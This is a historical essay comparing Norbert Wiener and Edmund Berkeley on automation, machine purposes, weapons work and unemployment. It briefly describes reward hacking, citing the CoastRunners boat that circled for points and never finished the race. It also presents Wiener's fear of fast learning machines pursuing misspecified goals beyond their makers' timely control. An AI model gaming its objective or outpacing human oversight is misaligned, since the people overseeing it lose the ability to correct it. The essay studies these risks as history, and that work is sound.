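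Dubarle did not expect such a machine soon, because there was too much information to collect and people change the rules of the game as they play it. The Gallup Poll had just failed to predict the result of the 1948 American election. He saw only two ways to make people predictable enough. Either a skilled player would have to exploit the ignorance of the masses, or the masses would have to willingly hand their decisions to a privileged few. He feared a world state that used deliberate injustice to produce statistical happiness.

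Wiener quoted the review at length and answered that the real danger was that one person or a group might use the machine to increase their control over everyone else. He did not fear it as an independent ruler, because it was far too crude to have even a thousandth of a human being's independent purpose. He also warned that leaders might do without the machine and govern by political methods as narrow as if a machine had devised them. He believed both sides in the Cold War were already doing something like this with game theory, the mathematics of choosing a strategy against opponents who are choosing theirs.

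At this point Wiener placed the danger in people, writing that it came "not from the machine itself but from what man makes of it". Arthur Samuel, the engineer behind IBM's checkers program, found the same view in another of Wiener's papers. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, dates the paper to 1952 and quotes Wiener's judgment that machines have no independent will and are dangerous as a "material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings".

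### The monkey's paw and the genie

The same chapter of *The Human Use of Human Beings* ends with stories about stupidity rather than malice. Wiener thought Americans had plenty of "know-how" but very little "know-what", the ability to decide what their purposes should be. He told of an engineer who bought an expensive player piano because he liked the mechanism, though he had no particular interest in the music.

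In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a father uses a magic paw to wish for a sum of money. A man from his son's company then comes to the door to say that the son has died at the factory and that the company is offering that sum as a consolation. Wiener gives it as one hundred pounds in the book and, correctly, as two hundred in a 1960 article. The father gets exactly what he asked for, but he did not think to say that he did not want to lose his son for it, because any human listener would have known.

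Wiener compared the monkey's paw to a decision-making machine that cannot learn. He called such a machine "completely literal-minded", so people must know the principles it runs on before they let it decide their conduct. He compared a machine that can learn to the genie in the *Arabian Nights*, which comes out of its bottle intending to kill the fisherman who freed it. A machine that learns may make decisions that people would not have made or would not accept.

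His chess example explains the second comparison better than the genie does. The designer of a learning machine can make some behaviour a fixed constraint and some a preference that experience can change. If the designer leaves the rules of chess out of the constraints, Wiener wrote, the machine may change "without notice" into one that does a completely different task. An omission is enough to cause this, even if no one intends any harm.

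Wiener applied the same warning to organizations. When people work in a bureau, laboratory, army or corporation as "cogs and levers and rods" rather than as responsible human beings, he thought it mattered little that the parts were flesh and blood. Like a machine, an organization can carry out an order to the letter and produce a result nobody wanted. The company in Jacobs's story is such a machine, since it makes a fixed payment for a dead employee.

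### Purposes and speed

In December 1959, Wiener gave a lecture at a meeting of American scientists in Chicago. *Science* published it the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He began by rejecting the common saying that nothing can come out of a machine which has not been put into it. People took this to mean that they could always interrupt a machine and change its course. He argued that machines can go beyond some of their designers' limitations, and that this makes them both effective and dangerous.

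His evidence was the checkers program. In its simplest form, such a program scores each possible move by

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ,

where each f measures something about the position, such as the number of pieces or their mobility, and each w is the weight given to that measure. The program picks the move with the highest score. From time to time it stops playing, goes back over its past games and looks for the weights that best separate the games it won from those it lost. After 10 to 20 hours of this it could beat the person who had programmed it. The programmer had chosen the measures and the method, but he had not chosen the final weights and could not foresee the moves.

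Wiener then argued that a switch to turn the machine off is not enough, because a person supervising a very fast machine may be able to act but not know when to. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, a disease in which patients may have sound muscles but cannot stand, because their brains receive no signals about the position of their limbs. In the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy makes a broom carry water and nearly drowns because he cannot stop it. Even if the spell to stop it were somewhere in his master's library, he might drown before he found it.

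The article's factory example is weaker. An owner programs a bottle factory for maximum production and goes bankrupt because he learns too late that he should have stopped six months earlier. A real owner would surely notice six months' worth of unsold bottles. War suits the argument better, since a missile exchange leaves little time to change course. Wiener thought it quite likely that learning machines would one day help decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Nobody could train them on real nuclear wars, so they would have to learn from war games. If the rules for scoring the game did not match what the country wanted, the machine might choose a strategy that won on points but destroyed the country.

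Wiener concluded that people who cannot interrupt a machine in time must make sure they have given it the purpose they actually want, not "a colorful imitation of it". This is the lesson of the monkey's paw, but it matters more with machines because they may act too quickly for a person to correct a bad order halfway through, as one usually can with a slow assistant.

Wiener also changed his mind about Samuel Butler, whose novel *Erewhon* (1872) imagines machines that conquer humanity. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener had warned readers not to take Butler too seriously. By 1960 he thought Butler's catastrophe was coming nearer as machines improved. He compared machines to slaves, whom owners want to be both intelligent and obedient, although complete intelligence and complete obedience are incompatible.

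### Samuel's reply

Samuel replied in *Science* that September. In the passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie", has no will and, apart from the occasional malfunction, puts out only what someone has put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from them by following the programmer's rules. He argued that anyone who disagreed must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

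This is a good answer to Wiener's comparison with slaves. A clever slave evades his master's control because he has wishes of his own, and Wiener does not explain how a machine would come to have wishes. It is also a good answer to the story of the genie, which already has a grudge when the fisherman meets it.

But the bottle factory and the war game do not depend on the machine having a will. In both cases the machine pursues exactly the purpose someone gave it, and the harm follows because that purpose was wrong. Samuel showed where a machine's instructions come from, but not that the person who gave them can foresee the results or stop the machine in time. His own program had beaten him with weights that no one had chosen for it. His idea of "subsidiary intentions" is also compatible with Wiener's point, because a programmer who tells a machine to win a war game on points may never have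 thought of sacrificing a city, but the machine could derive that step from the rules.

Samuel was still unconvinced in 1981, when he wrote that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, that his fears had proved largely unjustified, and that computers had done a great deal of good. The automatic factory, as Wiener had imagined it, was still not fully realized. These are fair criticisms of Wiener's forecast to Reuther. They are weaker against his 1960 article, because years of useful computing do not show that a fast machine is safe when someone has given it the wrong purpose.

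## Where the two disagreed, and how historians have compared them

Between 1948 and 1950, Berkeley and Wiener both feared the people who would own the machines and decide what to use them for. Neither expected machines to attack people of their own accord. Both thought that nobody could stop the new techniques and that scientists owed the public a warning. In a passage Heims quotes from the 1950 edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener warned against "a purely selfish exploitation" of the machines, and Berkeley could have used the phrase in his own chapter 12. They differed over how machines would do harm, who should prevent it, and what would happen to jobs.

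### Setting the dial

Berkeley's factory scheduler takes in each order, its urgency, and the materials, equipment and workers it requires, and produces the best schedule. Berkeley devotes one sentence to the step in which the owner decides what "best" means and sets the machine for it, as he would set a thermostat.

Suppose an owner tells the machine to score each schedule by how well it meets urgent orders and to pick the one with the highest score. Schedule A scores 100 and requires 60-hour weeks, while schedule B scores 95 and requires 40-hour weeks. The machine picks A. The owner would have chosen B, but he never mentioned hours because a human foreman would have known to consider them.

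The owner can fix this by subtracting p points for every weekly hour above 40. A then scores 100 − 20p and B still scores 95, so B beats A once p is above 0.25. Suppose he sets p at 0.3, which lowers A's score to 94. The machine now picks a third schedule, C, which has 40-hour weeks and scores 99 because it leaves no time to maintain the equipment. The owner has to account for maintenance too, and for anything else he has left out.

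Berkeley did not discuss this problem, but he could have given a good reply. The owner can read the schedule before anyone works to it, easily spot the sixty-hour weeks, and change the setting the same morning. This is probably enough for a factory that plans its work once a week.

The reply fails if the owner cannot detect a problem in time. In his 1960 article Wiener argued that programming a machine to learn takes away "an effective understanding of many of the stages" by which it reaches its conclusions. He expected poor results when two "essentially foreign" agencies work towards a common purpose that one has not fully explained to the other. A thermostat is a misleading model for such cases because it controls a single quantity that its owner can feel.

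Readers have sometimes thought that Wiener feared the machine itself. The Marxist economist Ernest Mandel credited him with the theory that machines would eventually make decisions independently of human judgment. Adamson, in *The socialism of Norbert Wiener*, calls this a mistake and quotes Wiener's statement that the machine was far too crude for such independence. Adamson is right about the book Mandel cited, but Wiener's 1960 article, in which machines "escape" the full control of their makers, is closer to Mandel's reading.

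The two men also differed over machines that would study the whole economy. Berkeley looked forward to answering economic questions "by calculation instead of by arguments and counting noses". One of his examples, how a rise in the price of steel would affect farming, is a question of fact that a better model would help answer. His other example, how much industry must pay in wages for consumers to buy what it makes, already assumes a goal that people might dispute. Wiener doubted that social statistics were good enough for such work, and when he discussed the governing machine he worried about who would use the answers.

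A later experiment supports Wiener's view of the source of danger. In *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild*, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei (2016), then at the AI company OpenAI, described a program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. They wanted it to finish the race, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course. The program instead circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It never finished, yet on average it scored 20 per cent higher than human players. No antisocial person was controlling the program, which did what its score rewarded. The case does not weaken Berkeley's fear of people who deliberately misuse machines, and his reply would have worked here, since the researchers could see the boat circling and change the score.

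### Public agencies or personal refusal

Berkeley wanted public bodies to control robot machines. Wiener, who had little faith in officials, refused to help build the dangerous ones, took his warning to the unions and hoped for a society with different values. In *Cybernetics* he wrote that he and his colleagues could only hand their science over to "the world of Belsen and Hiroshima". According to Heims, he avoided money from government agencies or corporations that might compromise his independence, and resigned from the National Academy of Sciences to remain an outsider. He did not oppose all government action. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* he complained that industrialists treated new machinery as no business of the government's, though he never proposed an agency himself.

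An agency can also bind the engineer who replaces a scientist who refuses to work on missiles, which is its great advantage over individual refusal. Berkeley's inspectors would visit the missile factory whoever worked there. Wiener's best answer is that the agency would belong to the governments that want the missiles, as the Atomic Energy Commission did. A scientist can refuse without waiting for Congress or the United Nations, or trusting them.

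An engineer who refuses to work on a weapon does not delay it if an equally good engineer starts the same day; he only avoids taking part himself. Refusal does more when few people have the skill, when many refuse together, or when a public refusal persuades others.

Wiener had a rare skill, but his case shows that this may count for little once the work is on paper. In the 1947 letter he wrote that he did not expect to publish future work that might do damage "in the hands of irresponsible militarists". In 1949 his wartime theory of prediction came out as a book, *Extrapolation, Interpolation, and Smoothing of Stationary Time Series*. This did not strictly break his word, since the work was already done, but an engineer who wanted the mathematics could now buy it. He also remained a professor at MIT, which Heims describes as heavily involved in the partnership between science and government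 that Wiener criticized. His refusal had more value as publicity. He was glad his paper was hard to obtain, because the request for it gave him an occasion to raise the moral question.

Berkeley's locksmith gave the usual excuse that the stranger would find someone else. Berkeley wanted the whole profession to accept a duty to check its customers, so that the stranger would have trouble finding a replacement. This is a better plan than lone refusal, but it requires the profession to agree, and the ACM did not. Saul Gorn's first position, that the association had a purely scientific function, resembles that of the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy, one of Wiener's mentors, who called real mathematics harmless. Heims writes that Wiener thought Hardy's attitude "pure escapism".

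On weapons work, Berkeley moved much closer to Wiener's 1947 position. Longo quotes a January 1952 article in *Astounding Science Fiction* in which Berkeley counted himself among people "who do not wish to be contaminated with classified information". In 1958 he wrote the locksmith parable, and in 1972 he told people who worked on military uses of computers to quit.

Still, Berkeley's locksmith only has to check his customers, and some might pass. Wiener left less room for exceptions. Adamson quotes his 1954 view that there is eventually "no distinction between arming ourselves and arming our enemies". The design of a weapon may leak, and even if it does not, everyone else learns from the weapon's existence that it can work.

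They also disagreed about sharing scientific information. Both hated secrecy, but Wiener was willing to withhold his own results. Longo places Berkeley among those who believed that sharing such information openly was the best way to get countries to cooperate. That openness could also help missile designers. Wiener's position is less consistent, but it takes more account of what happens to results after publication.

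By 1958 Berkeley was also using Wiener's vocabulary, which he had left out of the index of *Giant Brains*. His notes on the October meeting of the ACM committee, which Longo found in Berkeley's papers, discuss how computers might analyse "any organism in its cybernetic aspect". He wrote that the unified society of mankind would begin to disintegrate without a proper balance of communication and controls. Yet he used these ideas to argue that computers could answer questions in social science, the field where Wiener had thought the new mathematics would do least good.

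Neither man solved the problem of the scientist who, unlike a missile engineer, cannot tell how his work will be used. At the end of his 1960 article, Wiener pointed out that science as a whole moves so slowly that one scientist sees only a small part of the process and can only partly judge whether it serves the ends he cares about. He asked scientists to use their imagination and not to assume that faster was better, which is sensible advice but would not have helped the locksmith decide whether to take the job.

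### Jobs after 1950

Berkeley saw unemployment as a problem of how to share abundance. He ended chapter 12 by looking forward to the robot machine as "our deliverer from the long hard chores of many centuries", once society could guarantee physical safety and adequate employment. Wiener agreed that the end of repetitive factory work might be a good thing in the long run, although he feared that people would fill their free time with something as trivial as most radio and films. His main worry was the time before any benefit arrived, which he expected to be a "transitional period of disastrous confusion", especially if a war brought the machines in suddenly.

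Wiener's point about speed is a serious objection to Berkeley's plan. A rule for dividing profits does not help a worker who loses his job two years before Congress passes it. Berkeley could have replied that the speed would matter much less if the rule were already in force. He could also have asked what Wiener proposed instead, since people cannot vote for a society based on values "other than buying or selling" until someone says what its laws would be.

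Wiener's forecast is easy to test because he said when it would come true. In August 1949 he told Reuther to expect a critical situation in ten to twenty years (between 1959 and 1969). In his last book, *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), he wrote that unemployment from automation was "no longer conjectural" and had become a vital problem for modern society.

Congress was also worried, and in August 1964 it established the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, whose fourteen members came from universities, business and the unions and included Reuther. Unemployment was then 5 per cent, according to a review of the commission's report in The New York Review of Books, while the president's economic advisers considered 4 per cent normal. At the worst of the 1930s it had been about 25 per cent. By February 1966, when the commission published *Technology and the American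 Economy*, the rate had fallen to 3.8 per cent, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist (2014).

The commission summed up its view in the phrase "technology eliminates jobs, not work". Low unemployment in a boom does not prove that machines did no harm, since a machinist who loses his trade and becomes a watchman still counts as employed. But Wiener had predicted unemployment far worse than that of the 1930s depression, and nothing like it happened in the years he named.

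The commission made far-reaching proposals even though unemployment was falling. According to Bunk, a website on American history, they included a basic income for all families, free public education through grade 14 (two years beyond high school) and guaranteed full employment. Berkeley had asked in 1949 for help for people who lost their jobs to machines, and for a public body to study the problem and advise on it. The United States had such a body for about eighteen months, but without the "measure of control" he also wanted. Congress adopted neither the basic income nor the employment guarantee. The boom had made the problem look less urgent, a difficulty for any plan to share out abundance before a crisis.

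The longer record also goes against Wiener's forecast that the average person would have nothing left to sell. Mindell and Reynolds (2020), in the final report of an MIT task force on work, show that the share of adults in paid employment rose for most of the previous 125 years, and estimate that more than 60 per cent of the jobs people did in 2018 had not been "invented" in 1940. These figures don't show how the displaced workers themselves fared, because a new job may go to someone younger in another city.

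A 2015 article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine is more favorable to Wiener. It notes that manufacturing jobs were vanishing faster, as a percentage of the American economy, than during the Great Depression, and that robots had begun to learn and program themselves, as he had feared. It concludes that perhaps "Norbert wasn't so far off after all". The decline in factory work is real but falls short of his prediction, because he also expected machines to take office work, and offices still employed a great many people in 2015.

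Berkeley was also wrong to forecast that robot machines would probably cause considerably more technological unemployment than earlier machines had. His way of putting the question has held up better than his forecast. Conversable Economist suggests that an economist today would worry at least as much about rising inequality as about lost jobs, and inequality concerns who gets the gains. The same writer accepts the commission's phrase for the 1960s but reports that economists dispute whether it will stay true. The employment record up to 2018 cannot settle that dispute, because the machines of those years could do only a small part of the judging that people do at work.

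### What historians have made of them

No book or article appears to focus on Berkeley and Wiener together. Historians have written about one or the other, and any comparisons they make are usually with someone else.

Longo compares Berkeley with Douglas Engelbart, the American engineer who invented the computer mouse. Both men thought people and machines working together could save the world. Some people found Engelbart "kooky", but he became a hero of computer history, while historians largely wrote Berkeley out of it. Longo attributes the difference to the times they lived in. During the Cold War the government treated scientific knowledge as a matter of national security. It humiliated the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in a famous hearing and questioned many less famous people behind closed doors. Longo gives Berkeley as an example of how such hearings affected people's lives. The publisher's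 summary of *Edmund Berkeley and the Social Responsibility of Computer Professionals* adds that his ideas about developing computers in the public interest "did not prevail".

Wiener is a harder test of this explanation than Engelbart. He lived through the same years and refused military work earlier and more publicly than Berkeley, but still became famous. His mathematics probably protected him. Heims spent several years asking scientists what they thought of Wiener's social concerns. According to Technology and Society's *Norbert Wiener and the Counter-Tradition to the Dream of Mastery*, they typically answered that he was a great mathematician but also an eccentric. Colleagues who thought his politics foolish still had to use his theorems. Berkeley, by contrast, was a publisher and organizer who depended on subscribers, customers and the goodwill of an association he kept criticizing.

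Wiener's fame did not last either. Adamson writes that he disappeared from popular discussion soon after his death in 1964, largely because he had called for scientists to reject military funding. If so, politics damaged both men's reputations. Wiener's warnings may also simply have faded along with the fear of "electronic brains" and the word he had coined, "cybernetics". Stephan (2016), reviewing Ronald Kline's history *The Cybernetics Moment* (2015) for IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, writes that by the 1980s people had grown used to computers and found them less threatening, and the public had largely forgotten the word.

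Kline's book traces cybernetics and information theory from their rise as supposedly universal sciences to their decline. The description on the bookseller's site Schweitzer Online names six people whose lives and work the book analyses, including Wiener, Claude Shannon and Margaret Mead but not Berkeley. His absence from the list is understandable in a history of cybernetics, since he contributed nothing to its theory, but he helped spread the popular image of the computer as a brain, which is part of Kline's subject.

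Adamson calls Wiener a founder of computer ethics and does not mention Berkeley. He argues that Wiener was unusual among technologists because he turned his horror at Hiroshima into a general theory that technologists are individually responsible for how their work is used. Berkeley's locksmith parable makes much the same claim. Wiener made it eleven years earlier and tied it to a much deeper account of machines, so it is fair to call him a founder. But Berkeley got a professional association to debate this responsibility and persuaded a committee to put it in writing, and a history of computer ethics should include that too.

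Other historians value Berkeley for different reasons. Atsushi Akera's article *Edmund Berkeley and the Origins of ACM*, in Communications of the ACM, is about Berkeley as an organizer who brought mathematicians, engineers and manufacturers together. In *Another question*, a 2009 mailing-list discussion among historians of computing, Thomas Haigh credited *Giant Brains* with the earliest broad account he knew of the computer as a universal machine for handling information. He compared Berkeley with Shannon, whose information theory mattered to computer builders, and did not mention Wiener.

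Mamo's dissertation on computers and white-collar work from 1945 to 1975, *Post-Industrial Engineering* (2011), provides context for comparing Berkeley and Wiener, although that is not its purpose. Mamo argues that artificial intelligence grew out of attempts to automate routine decisions in large organizations. Berkeley had worked on that problem at Prudential, and Wiener had predicted the result. Mamo also rejects the familiar story in which computing began under central control and later became a tool of individual freedom. Berkeley fits that story badly, since he both wanted a government commission for robot machines and sold logic kits to the public by mail for twenty dollars.
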